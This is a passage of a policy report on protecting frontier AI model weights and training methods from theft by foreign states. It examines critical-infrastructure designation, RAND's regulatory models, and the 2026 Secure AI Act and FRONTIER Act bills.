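Some executives have a more practical complaint, DiMolfetta reported in November. They say the help they get from military investigators is often one-sided. One likely reason is that investigators' findings are classified, so a company can report a suspicious contact and hear nothing more. Companies that get nothing back will eventually stop reporting.

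The Nvidia case may be an example, since the company's response suggests that nobody had warned it about the executive in Singapore. But officials can have good reasons to stay silent, because a warning might expose a source or damage an innocent person's career. CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026) argues that responses to such allegations must rest on evidence. An agency could still share general information, such as how foreign intelligence services approach executives, before it can prove anything about a particular person.

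### What a partnership should show within a year

The agencies' deadline was October 3, 2026, so October 2027 would be a fair time to judge the program. The thresholds below are rough judgments, and the labs and agencies could reasonably choose others if they agreed on them before seeing the results.

| Measure | Result that would count as working |
|---|---|
| Participation | Every leading US lab has let government testers attack the systems that hold its best unreleased weights |
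| Repairs | Labs fix at least 90% of serious flaws within 90 days, and new tests confirm the repairs |
| Resistance to attack | In a second exercise, equally skilled testers need at least twice as long to reach the decoy, or the lab catches them first |
| Useful warnings | Most labs say in a confidential survey that they received a specific warning and acted on it |
| Separation from other disputes | No agency has used a lab's test results to win a contract or export dispute |
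| Public reporting | The government publishes totals for participation and repairs, without details that would help attackers |

The number of briefings or members wouldn't show that security had improved, and neither would a year without a publicly known theft. The agencies running the program shouldn't be the only ones evaluating it. An outside auditor with clearances, such as a team from the Government Accountability Office, could check the test reports and give Congress a fuller account than the public gets.

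The repair figures would be the most informative, provided the auditor also recorded why flaws stayed open. If labs tried to fix them but lacked the technology, more joint research would be the right response. If labs left a serious flaw open despite knowing how to fix it at a reasonable cost, more government advice probably wouldn't change their minds.

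## Designating AI as critical infrastructure

The federal government treats power companies, hospitals, banks and water utilities as critical infrastructure, a status that gives them a lead agency, regular meetings with officials and free security services. In 2026 two Washington groups proposed extending that status to AI. The change would be quick because it needs only a presidential directive, but it would create few binding duties. It is also poorly suited to preventing theft, because Congress and successive presidents designed the system to keep services running.

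### How designation works

A 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would badly damage national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Presidents decide which sectors qualify. The current list is in National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which President Biden issued in April 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) notes that a later president can change or rescind the memorandum without Congress. President Trump ordered a review of infrastructure policy in March 2025 but has not announced a replacement.

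There are 16 sectors. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists their lead agencies:

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security, through CISA | Chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| Homeland Security with another agency | Government facilities; transportation |
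| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

The lead agency assesses the sector's risks, writes a plan every two years and works with the companies. From 2006 it did much of this through paired councils, one of companies and one of officials, which could meet in private. Homeland Security ended the legal framework for those meetings in March 2025 and replaced it in July 2026 with a system called ANCHOR-CI. CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, an opinion piece by a former CISA employee, explains that CISA's director can now approve or remove any member of a sector council. The new system also allows councils on threats that cross sectors,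 and the piece suggests AI as a subject for one.

Companies also exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centers, which industries mostly run and pay for themselves. An industry can have one without being designated critical infrastructure. Space is not one of the 16 designated sectors, but Visner (2026) told a House subcommittee that the space industry has had a center since 2019, funded mainly by its members.

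Designation would mainly add a duty to report cyber incidents. A 2022 law will require certain infrastructure companies to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours, once the agency finishes the rule implementing it. CISA proposed that rule in April 2024 and was still inviting comments in early 2026. The draft covers companies above a certain size in any of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and each company determines its own sector.

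### Where binding duties come from

Electricity companies have some of the strictest security rules of any sector, under a separate law. After the 2003 blackout, Congress made reliability standards for the power grid mandatory. An industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the standards, and a federal commission approves them. Companies must, for example, check the identity and seven-year criminal history of staff with access to important control systems. Violations can bring fines of more than $1 million a day. Under another statute, the Energy Secretary can order grid operators to take emergency measures during an attack.

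Congress let such a law expire in July 2023, ending CISA's authority to enforce antiterrorism rules at chemical plants. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Chemicals remained a designated critical infrastructure sector, but CISA's inspectors could then only offer advice.

Defense contractors are a designated critical infrastructure sector, but their duties to clear staff, limit foreign ownership and accept inspections come from the clearance rules and their contracts. Designating AI labs would therefore not impose those duties on them.

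NSM-22 tells agencies to use their existing regulatory powers to set minimum requirements and to propose new powers where needed, but a president can't give an agency regulatory power that Congress has withheld. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) goes further than the memorandum and describes each lead agency as having authority to set minimum security requirements. The chemical case suggests otherwise, because CISA stayed in charge of that sector but could no longer enforce anything.

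### The two proposals of 2026

The American Security Project, a think tank, published its proposal in June, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) followed in August with *The Invisible Backbone*.

| | American Security Project | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| What belongs to the sector | Large AI data centers | Labs and their models, data centers, AI chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers |
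| Lead agency | CISA | CISA |
| Main worry | Attacks and power failures that stop data centers | Attacks on a few models that many other systems depend on, including theft of weights |
| Security rules | Minimum standards that depend on a site's size and the sensitivity of its work | Audits of data centers, leading to enforceable standards |

The American Security Project wants to protect "continuity of compute", meaning that data centers keep working through attacks and accidents. Its clearest example is the March 2026 Iranian drone strikes on three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The group would take its size threshold from a 2025 executive order on permits, which covers sites that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A lab's largest training site could qualify, but its offices and the researchers who know its methods would be outside the sector.

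ARI's definition includes the labs and lists model weights among their core assets. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote it, favors CISA because the agency already coordinates across government and AI is spreading into every sector, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. ARI also wants intelligence agencies to assess threats to AI and share what they can with companies, and it wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund the technology needed for better security.

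The American Security Project suggests Congress could instead pass H.R. 5927, the Securing Reliable Power for Advanced Technologies Act. The bill would extend the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to selected AI infrastructure projects. That might help data centers get power equipment sooner, but it would do little to protect them from espionage.

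CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has resisted treating AI as a sector. In GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he describes AI as a capability that depends on infrastructure, and says the things that make it work, such as data centers, are "probably critical". His position is closer to the American Security Project's than to ARI's, but he also wants to shift the focus from whole sectors to specific assets. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* that CISA's October strategic plan mentions AI only briefly.

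The White House has relied on voluntary partnerships, and its June memo on guarding frontier models and data centers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*) did not designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. Andersen was responding to some industries' calls for designation, though the labs' best-known requests are for other measures, such as a federal law (OpenAI) and a testing regime (Anthropic).

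### Theft interrupts nothing

The 2001 definition of critical infrastructure depends on what would happen if an asset stopped working, but a model keeps working after its weights are stolen. If a foreign intelligence service copied a lab's weights, the lab's customers would notice nothing. Destroying a dangerous model that a lab had never released would inconvenience nobody outside the company, so the model would hardly count as critical infrastructure, but its theft could be a disaster.

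ARI has a partial answer. A thief could study stolen weights for weaknesses and then attack hospitals or banks that use the same model. An intruder who can copy weights may also be able to alter them. In those cases, theft leads to the kind of disruption the system was meant to prevent. But this argument doesn't cover a state that steals a model to speed up its own AI research, which Aschenbrenner feared most.

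Measures that keep an AI service running can even make its model weights easier to steal. Suppose a data center is out of service 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. A second site that fails independently would reduce the time without any service to less than an hour. But that site needs its own copy of the weights, which gives thieves another target. Keeping the service running and preventing theft also conflict during a break-in, when the security team may want to disconnect servers that customers are using.

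Some parts of designation would still help against theft:

- **Incident reporting.** The 2022 law covers a substantial loss of confidentiality as well as interrupted service, so hackers who copied a model's weights would probably trigger it. CISA could then warn other labs. The lab has to notice the theft first, however, and an employee who describes a training method to a rival has probably not caused a cyber incident.
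- **Threat intelligence.** Homeland Security sponsors security clearances for some people at infrastructure companies so that they can read classified warnings. This would be useful if the warnings covered spies as well as saboteurs. NSPM-11 already offers labs threat intelligence without designation.
- **Physical security.** Guards and checks on data center staff protect against thieves as well as bombers. The American Security Project notes that no federal rule now requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center.
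- **Planning for isolation.** CISA helps companies prepare to cut themselves off from outside networks and recover. A lab that can do this quickly could stop a theft in progress. With the capped connection in the earlier example, an intruder cut off after three days would have copied only about a quarter of a terabyte.

Backup generators, spare data centers and faster power permits would do almost nothing to prevent theft, although they are much of what the American Security Project wants. CISA's free security software would probably help a small water utility more than a lab with its own large security team.

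A president could write a directive that covers theft better. President George W. Bush's 2003 directive told agencies to guard against efforts to "destroy, incapacitate, or exploit" infrastructure. Copying a model to use it against its owner's country arguably exploits it. New wording would change what officials look for but give them no new powers over the labs.

### Objections to a new sector

Frontier AI labs arguably already belong to the information technology sector, which includes software developers and service providers and has CISA as its lead agency. In 2024 the Biden White House considered adding space and the bioeconomy as sectors and rejected both. Officials said that space was already part of many other sectors and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough.

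ARI replies that no existing regulator covers AI's risks, and that poisoned training data and stolen weights have no parallel in other sectors. This reply works better against the reason for refusing to designate the bioeconomy than against the reason for refusing to designate space. ARI's case depends on AI being used throughout every other sector, which is close to what officials said about space. A council on AI threats under ANCHOR-CI could bring labs, cloud companies and chipmakers together without deciding whether AI should be designated as critical infrastructure.

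CISA may also have too few people to take on more work. Montgomery (2026) told a House subcommittee in April that the agency was operating at less than half its capacity. In October it was still rebuilding after staffing cuts, according to DiMolfetta (2026). The American Security Project proposes giving CISA more staff and money, but only Congress can provide the money. If a president designated AI as critical infrastructure before Congress did so, the labs could have a lead agency that could offer them little help.

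Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop that he expected a turf war over who should be in charge, since the Commerce and Treasury Departments have played larger roles in AI policy under Trump. He had seen the effort to designate space as critical infrastructure get stuck on the same question.

The size of the sector is awkward too. There are only about five frontier labs, so a council for them alone would consist of direct competitors, and officials could call each company instead. ARI's broader sector would include chip factories and cloud platforms, whose operators worry mainly about supplies and outages. That council could easily give little attention to espionage against the labs.

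Companies also have reason to see designation as a first step toward regulation. NSM-22 moved federal policy away from purely voluntary partnerships, and ARI openly wants enforceable standards to follow. But hotels and shopping malls have belonged to a designated sector for about two decades without coming under a general federal security regime. That history should discourage anyone who wants binding rules for labs, because designation could let politicians claim to have acted while the labs' defenses stayed the same.

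### Naming firms instead of a sector

NSM-22 also allows a narrower approach, because it tells CISA to list "systemically important entities", organizations whose disruption or malfunction could cause cascading harm across the country. ARI would include AI companies on such a list. In the law firm Wiley Rein's client alert *New White House Policy Previews Increased Cybersecurity Oversight and Regulation*, Brown, Scott and colleagues (2024) expected listed companies to get priority for information and technical help, but also to face more regulatory expectations.

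Naming firms would suit an agency that is short of staff. The agency could send its best people to five labs without first deciding whether a maker of cooling equipment belongs to the AI sector. Naming firms would also be quick because, according to Hayden, ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk center, expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to eventually be designated in some form.

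However, past lists of key assets show how designation can go wrong. Homeland Security's database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and came to include petting zoos and water parks. The department later kept a much shorter priority list, with 1,404 assets in 2021, but officials and companies told government auditors that even this was of little use.

CISA is now trying again with about 100 companies, according to *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026). Officials started with companies whose services matter most to the economy, public safety and defense, then chose those that foreign hackers also seemed to value, based on five to six years of intelligence. Andersen has not publicly said whether any AI labs are among them.

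The intelligence half of that method suits AI labs well because it can identify a company that spies are targeting even if its services never fail. But a company must also pass the test based on service disruption, so a lab that keeps its best model to itself could be left out. The intelligence test would also miss companies targeted by hackers who go undetected. For labs, CISA could replace the disruption test with an estimate of the harm a foreign state could do with the company's secrets.

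A list of labs would still leave out the cloud companies and contractors that spies could use to reach the labs. Andersen gives the example of a port, where CISA would also need to talk to the power and telecommunications companies that serve it. CISA could invite a lab's suppliers to the same talks, but neither they nor the lab would have to follow its advice unless Congress gave an agency the power to require it.

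## Mandatory security standards written for AI developers

Congress could require AI labs to protect their models without turning them into defense contractors. A law written for this industry could set a security standard, have an agency check that labs meet it, and punish those that don't. It could leave out the contractor duties least suited to labs, such as the near-total exclusion of non-citizens. Unlike a voluntary partnership, it would bind labs that don't want to take part. RAND has published a detailed design for such a law, and two bills introduced in July 2026 would be partial steps toward one.

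### What RAND learned from other industries

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch and colleagues studied how government and industry bodies get American companies to follow security rules. They say they reviewed seven regimes, though one of their tables lists eight: those covering chemical plants, the power grid, nuclear reactors, classified contracts, unclassified defense data, cloud services for federal agencies, patient records and payment cards. They also read earlier research and held 17 interviews in early 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom worked at AI labs at the time.

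They concluded that a working regime needs four elements:

- leaders with the legal authority, staff and expertise to run it
- security requirements, which may prescribe particular measures or name a result and let companies decide how to reach it
- verification, through audits, inspections, reports or automated scans
- enforcement, through fines, the loss of a license or contract, or bad publicity

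The power grid comes closest to a success story. The industry formed NERC, the body that writes its standards, in response to a 1965 blackout that cut off power to more than 30 million people. The standards were voluntary at first, and some companies didn't fully follow them, although one careless utility can endanger the whole grid. NERC therefore asked Congress for the power to make them binding, which it received in 2005. The arrangement combined the industry's expertise with the government's authority. It also suited an industry in which every company depends on its neighbors' reliability. AI labs have less reason to police each other, because a theft from one doesn't stop another's service. In 2019, government auditors found that even the grid's standards left out some recommended cybersecurity practices.

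The patient-record rules under HIPAA, a 1996 law, fell short. They cover more than a million organizations, and for years the health department relied mainly on them to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread violations, and many organizations lacked basic safeguards. Its investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023 and at one point numbered 60, or about one for every 17,000 organizations.

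An AI regulator with 60 staff could assign 12 people to each of five frontier labs, so it could avoid HIPAA's main problem of having too few enforcement staff. Keeping up with the technology would be harder. Auditors found that the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants had not been updated in more than ten years, and AI guidance would become useless much sooner than that.

Mitch and colleagues could not determine which regime produced the best security, because little data on companies' security is public. Their cases are good evidence on how to get companies to comply, but much weaker evidence that compliance would stop an intelligence service.

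### Four models for AI

Mitch and colleagues sketch four ways to govern lab security and rate each one.

| Model | Security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces on all high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| Authorization for developers that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
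| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. The second model has the toughest standard in the study. It would require the equivalent of SL5 from developers whose AI models handle Secret or Top Secret data, while government-enforced standards would aim only for SL3 to SL4. The second model still gets a lower rating because a lab that found SL5 too expensive could stop selling to agencies that handle such data.

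Mitch and colleagues think that government-enforced standards may be warranted if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and that lighter arrangements make more sense for someone who expects less harm.

### A lab under government-enforced standards

Under the strictest model, Congress would turn CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, into a regulator. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee its major decisions. CAISI does not yet have a firm basis in law. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to provide one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

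Suppose a lab trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations. It would go through these steps:

1. **Registration.** The lab tells the regulator roughly how much computing the training took, what type of model it is and where the computing came from.
2. **Risk tier.** Anything above 10²⁶ operations goes in the highest tier. Developers between 10²³ and 10²⁶ must meet baseline standards and pass a yearly audit. Those below 10²³ register, meet the baseline and certify themselves.
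3. **Security plan.** The lab looks for weaknesses in its systems, staff practices and suppliers, then explains how it will fix them. Some measures are compulsory, at about SL3. Beyond those, the lab must achieve results, such as keeping state hackers from copying its weights, by methods it chooses.
4. **Inspection.** Officials review the plan, visit the site, interview staff and check whether the lab does what it wrote. The lab reports serious incidents within 72 hours and sends a risk report every quarter. Employees can report violations confidentially.
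5. **Penetration test.** Testers from the NSA or CISA attack the lab's systems and send the results to the regulator.
6. **Correction.** If the testers get the weights out, the lab receives a deadline, such as 30 days for a critical flaw. Officials check progress every month and can allow more time, which a lab that had to install new hardware would probably need.
7. **Penalty.** Fines start at $100,000 for problems such as late incident reports. For a critical failure that the lab doesn't fix, they start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day. The regulator can also halt training or deployment and publicly name the lab.

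The penetration test resembles the one in a voluntary partnership, but here the lab has to repair what the testers find.

The fines may be too small to matter to a large lab, and the power to halt training is a much stronger threat. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping the fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%. A lab with $50 billion in revenue would reach its $1 billion cap after about 200 days. In the earlier Gordon-Loeb example, raising security spending to the level best for society left the lab about $1.1 billion worse off, so it might prefer to pay the fine.

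The tiers would also go out of date. If the computing needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in two years. It would then fall into the middle tier, where developers don't have to defend against states, although it would be just as dangerous if stolen.

Standards based on results have a different weakness, which is that a lab can't prove that no intelligence service could get in. If testers can't break in, that shows only that one team couldn't do it in the time it had. Officials would have to judge how much evidence is enough, and labs would complain that the judgment was arbitrary. Fixed rules are clearer, and a security manager who worked under the rules for classified contracts said in an interview that this made them easier to follow. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid, and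 one warned that companies may check off the listed measures and assume they are secure.

### The Secure AI Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, or Secure AI Act (S. 5061), on July 21. It would require a developer to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, so a developer couldn't avoid this requirement by training a model with less computing power. A new board at NIST would develop the tests that determine which models qualify.

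Under the bill, a developer that withheld a model from the NSA would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model was on the market. It would first get seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. But developers could ignore the NSA's advice. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that the bill doesn't require government approval before release and has no provision for testing that takes longer than 21 days.

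The bill's provisions on lab security are all voluntary, although Warner's office says the bill would help protect AI from foreign adversaries (Office of Sen. Warner (2026)). The new board would publish recommendations on cybersecurity and on judging the risk from employees, and the NSA would offer guidance on threats to the models it tests. Labs could choose whether to report security incidents to a new database.

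The duty to give access applies only to models that a developer puts on the market. A lab could keep its most capable model for internal research without showing it to the NSA, even though foreign states may want that model most. Sending weights to the NSA also creates another copy to protect, though the agency probably guards its copy better than the lab guards its own.

### The FRONTIER Act

Two days after Warner's bill, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their duties grow with their size:

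- Every such developer must report the theft of model weights to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover cybersecurity for unpublished weights. An outside auditor checks every year whether the developer follows it.
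- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, must also hire a government-licensed organization to judge whether the plan is good enough. That organization reports at least every six months, and its review includes models that the developer uses only internally.

Violating these duties could cost up to $1 million a day. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, or allow it only with specified security measures. A first order would last up to 45 days, and later ones 90 days at a time. Officials could restrict a model for posing such a risk only through these orders. That might discourage improvised measures like the June export order, although officials could still cite a different reason.

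This is a stronger security law than Warner's because it requires large developers to protect their weights and report thefts. But it doesn't specify which attackers they must stop. A lab could write a plan to keep out criminals, follow it and pass its yearly audit, yet still be vulnerable to attack by a state.

The licensed organizations might object to such a plan, but they would judge it by whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The bill counts only certain incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage as catastrophic risks. A state that stole a model to speed up its own AI research would not clearly have caused such an incident. The bill also doesn't specifically require labs to protect their training methods.

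The Commerce Department could fill much of this gap. The bill gives the department 180 days to set minimum requirements for the plans, including their cybersecurity, and the department could require SL4. A later administration could weaken that requirement without new legislation. The department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so as training needs less computing power, a growing number of dangerous models would fall below the threshold and escape the law.

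| | Secure AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | A model's capabilities | Computing used in training, then the developer's revenue and spending |
| Protecting weights | Voluntary guidance | A binding plan for large developers |
| Reporting a theft | Voluntary | Within 72 hours |
| Outside checks | NSA access before release | Yearly audits, plus licensed assessors for the largest developers |
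| Required level of defense against states | None | None |

Neither bill had advanced far by early fall. Warner's went to the Senate Commerce Committee and had no cosponsors when AIP listed it (*Secure AI Development Act of 2026*, 2026). King & Spalding thought it unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends in early January. The FRONTIER Act began with five cosponsors and bipartisan support (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In late August, one Democrat was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Bills that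 don't pass by January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### A procedure for choosing the rules

A legislator who wanted to stop state attackers could reach a rule in four steps.

1. **Fix the attacker.** Decide whom the lab must keep out: criminals and insiders (SL3), ordinary state operations (SL4) or a state's top-priority operations (SL5). This depends on how much harm the attacker could do with what it stole, so people who disagree about AI's dangers will disagree here.
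2. **List the assets that need it.** Include only things that would give this attacker something it can't easily get another way. Published weights drop off the list at once.
3. **Pick the lightest rule that reaches that level.** Start with voluntary help, then consider a duty to report thefts, an audit of the company's own plan, a government standard with government tests and, last, clearances and ownership limits. At each point, ask whether a company could obey the rule fully and still leave open a known weakness that the chosen attacker could use. If it could, move to the next rule.
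4. **Set a capability threshold at which duties tighten.** The amount of computing can determine which models developers must test, and the test results can then determine the duties. Strong defenses take years to build, so the duty to prepare has to begin well before a model crosses the threshold.

The third step keeps costs down, but it favors light rules and could leave a lab exposed if legislators underestimated the attacker. Penetration tests would help reveal that mistake.

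### A leading lab with unreleased models

A hypothetical lab sells one model and keeps a stronger one for internal use, where it does much of the lab's AI research. Fifty engineers could copy the stronger model's weights, and 600 researchers know how the lab trains its models.

The attacker to plan for is a foreign state, which could use a stronger model to speed up its own AI program. A legislator might choose SL4 for now, because some of the technology for SL5 doesn't exist yet. Unreleased weights need that protection, as do training methods that rivals haven't discovered. SL3 may be enough for a model on sale, because rivals can use and imitate it. Its weights still need protection, because criminals who stole them could remove the model's safeguards.

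Voluntary help fails the test in the third step, because the lab could decline to install hardware limits on outgoing data. An audit of the lab's own plan also fails if the plan aims only at SL3. A binding SL4 standard for the unreleased weights, with government penetration tests, is the first rule that passes. The lab would vet the 50 engineers closely but wouldn't need a citizenship rule for the 600 researchers.

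Training methods are harder to protect by law, because an inspector can check who has access to a document but not what a researcher tells a friend. A lab could restrict its newest methods to a small, vetted team, but legislators would have to accept weaker protection for its other methods.

The law could impose stricter duties once tests show that a model can carry out a major research project without human help. The lab would then have to move that model to SL5 within six months, the time the SL5 draft allows for the switch. For the lab to meet that deadline, the law would have to require it to start preparing now, at considerable cost, for a threshold its models might not reach for years.

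### A smaller developer that publishes its weights

A company of 80 people might train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and let anyone download it. A foreign state would not need to steal the weights. The likelier threat is a criminal who tampers with the model before release, so that thousands of users download a version with a hidden flaw. The company would therefore need to protect its training data, the finished model file until its release, and any customer records.

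Good commercial security would cover most of this, and the company could digitally sign the file so users can detect later changes. Voluntary help is probably enough. RAND's middle tier would instead require a security plan and a yearly audit, with no exception for published weights. The FRONTIER Act would not apply to the company, because its model falls below the computing threshold.

If tests show that the company's next model could help someone make a biological weapon, stronger security wouldn't be enough, because publishing the model would give terrorists the same access as a theft. The law would also need a rule on release. The Secure AI Act would give the NSA three weeks to examine such a model, but the company could publish it whatever the agency found.

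If the company had to keep the model private, its weights would become worth stealing for the first time. A firm of 80 people could hardly build SL4 defenses on its own, but it might rent space in a secure data center run by a larger company.
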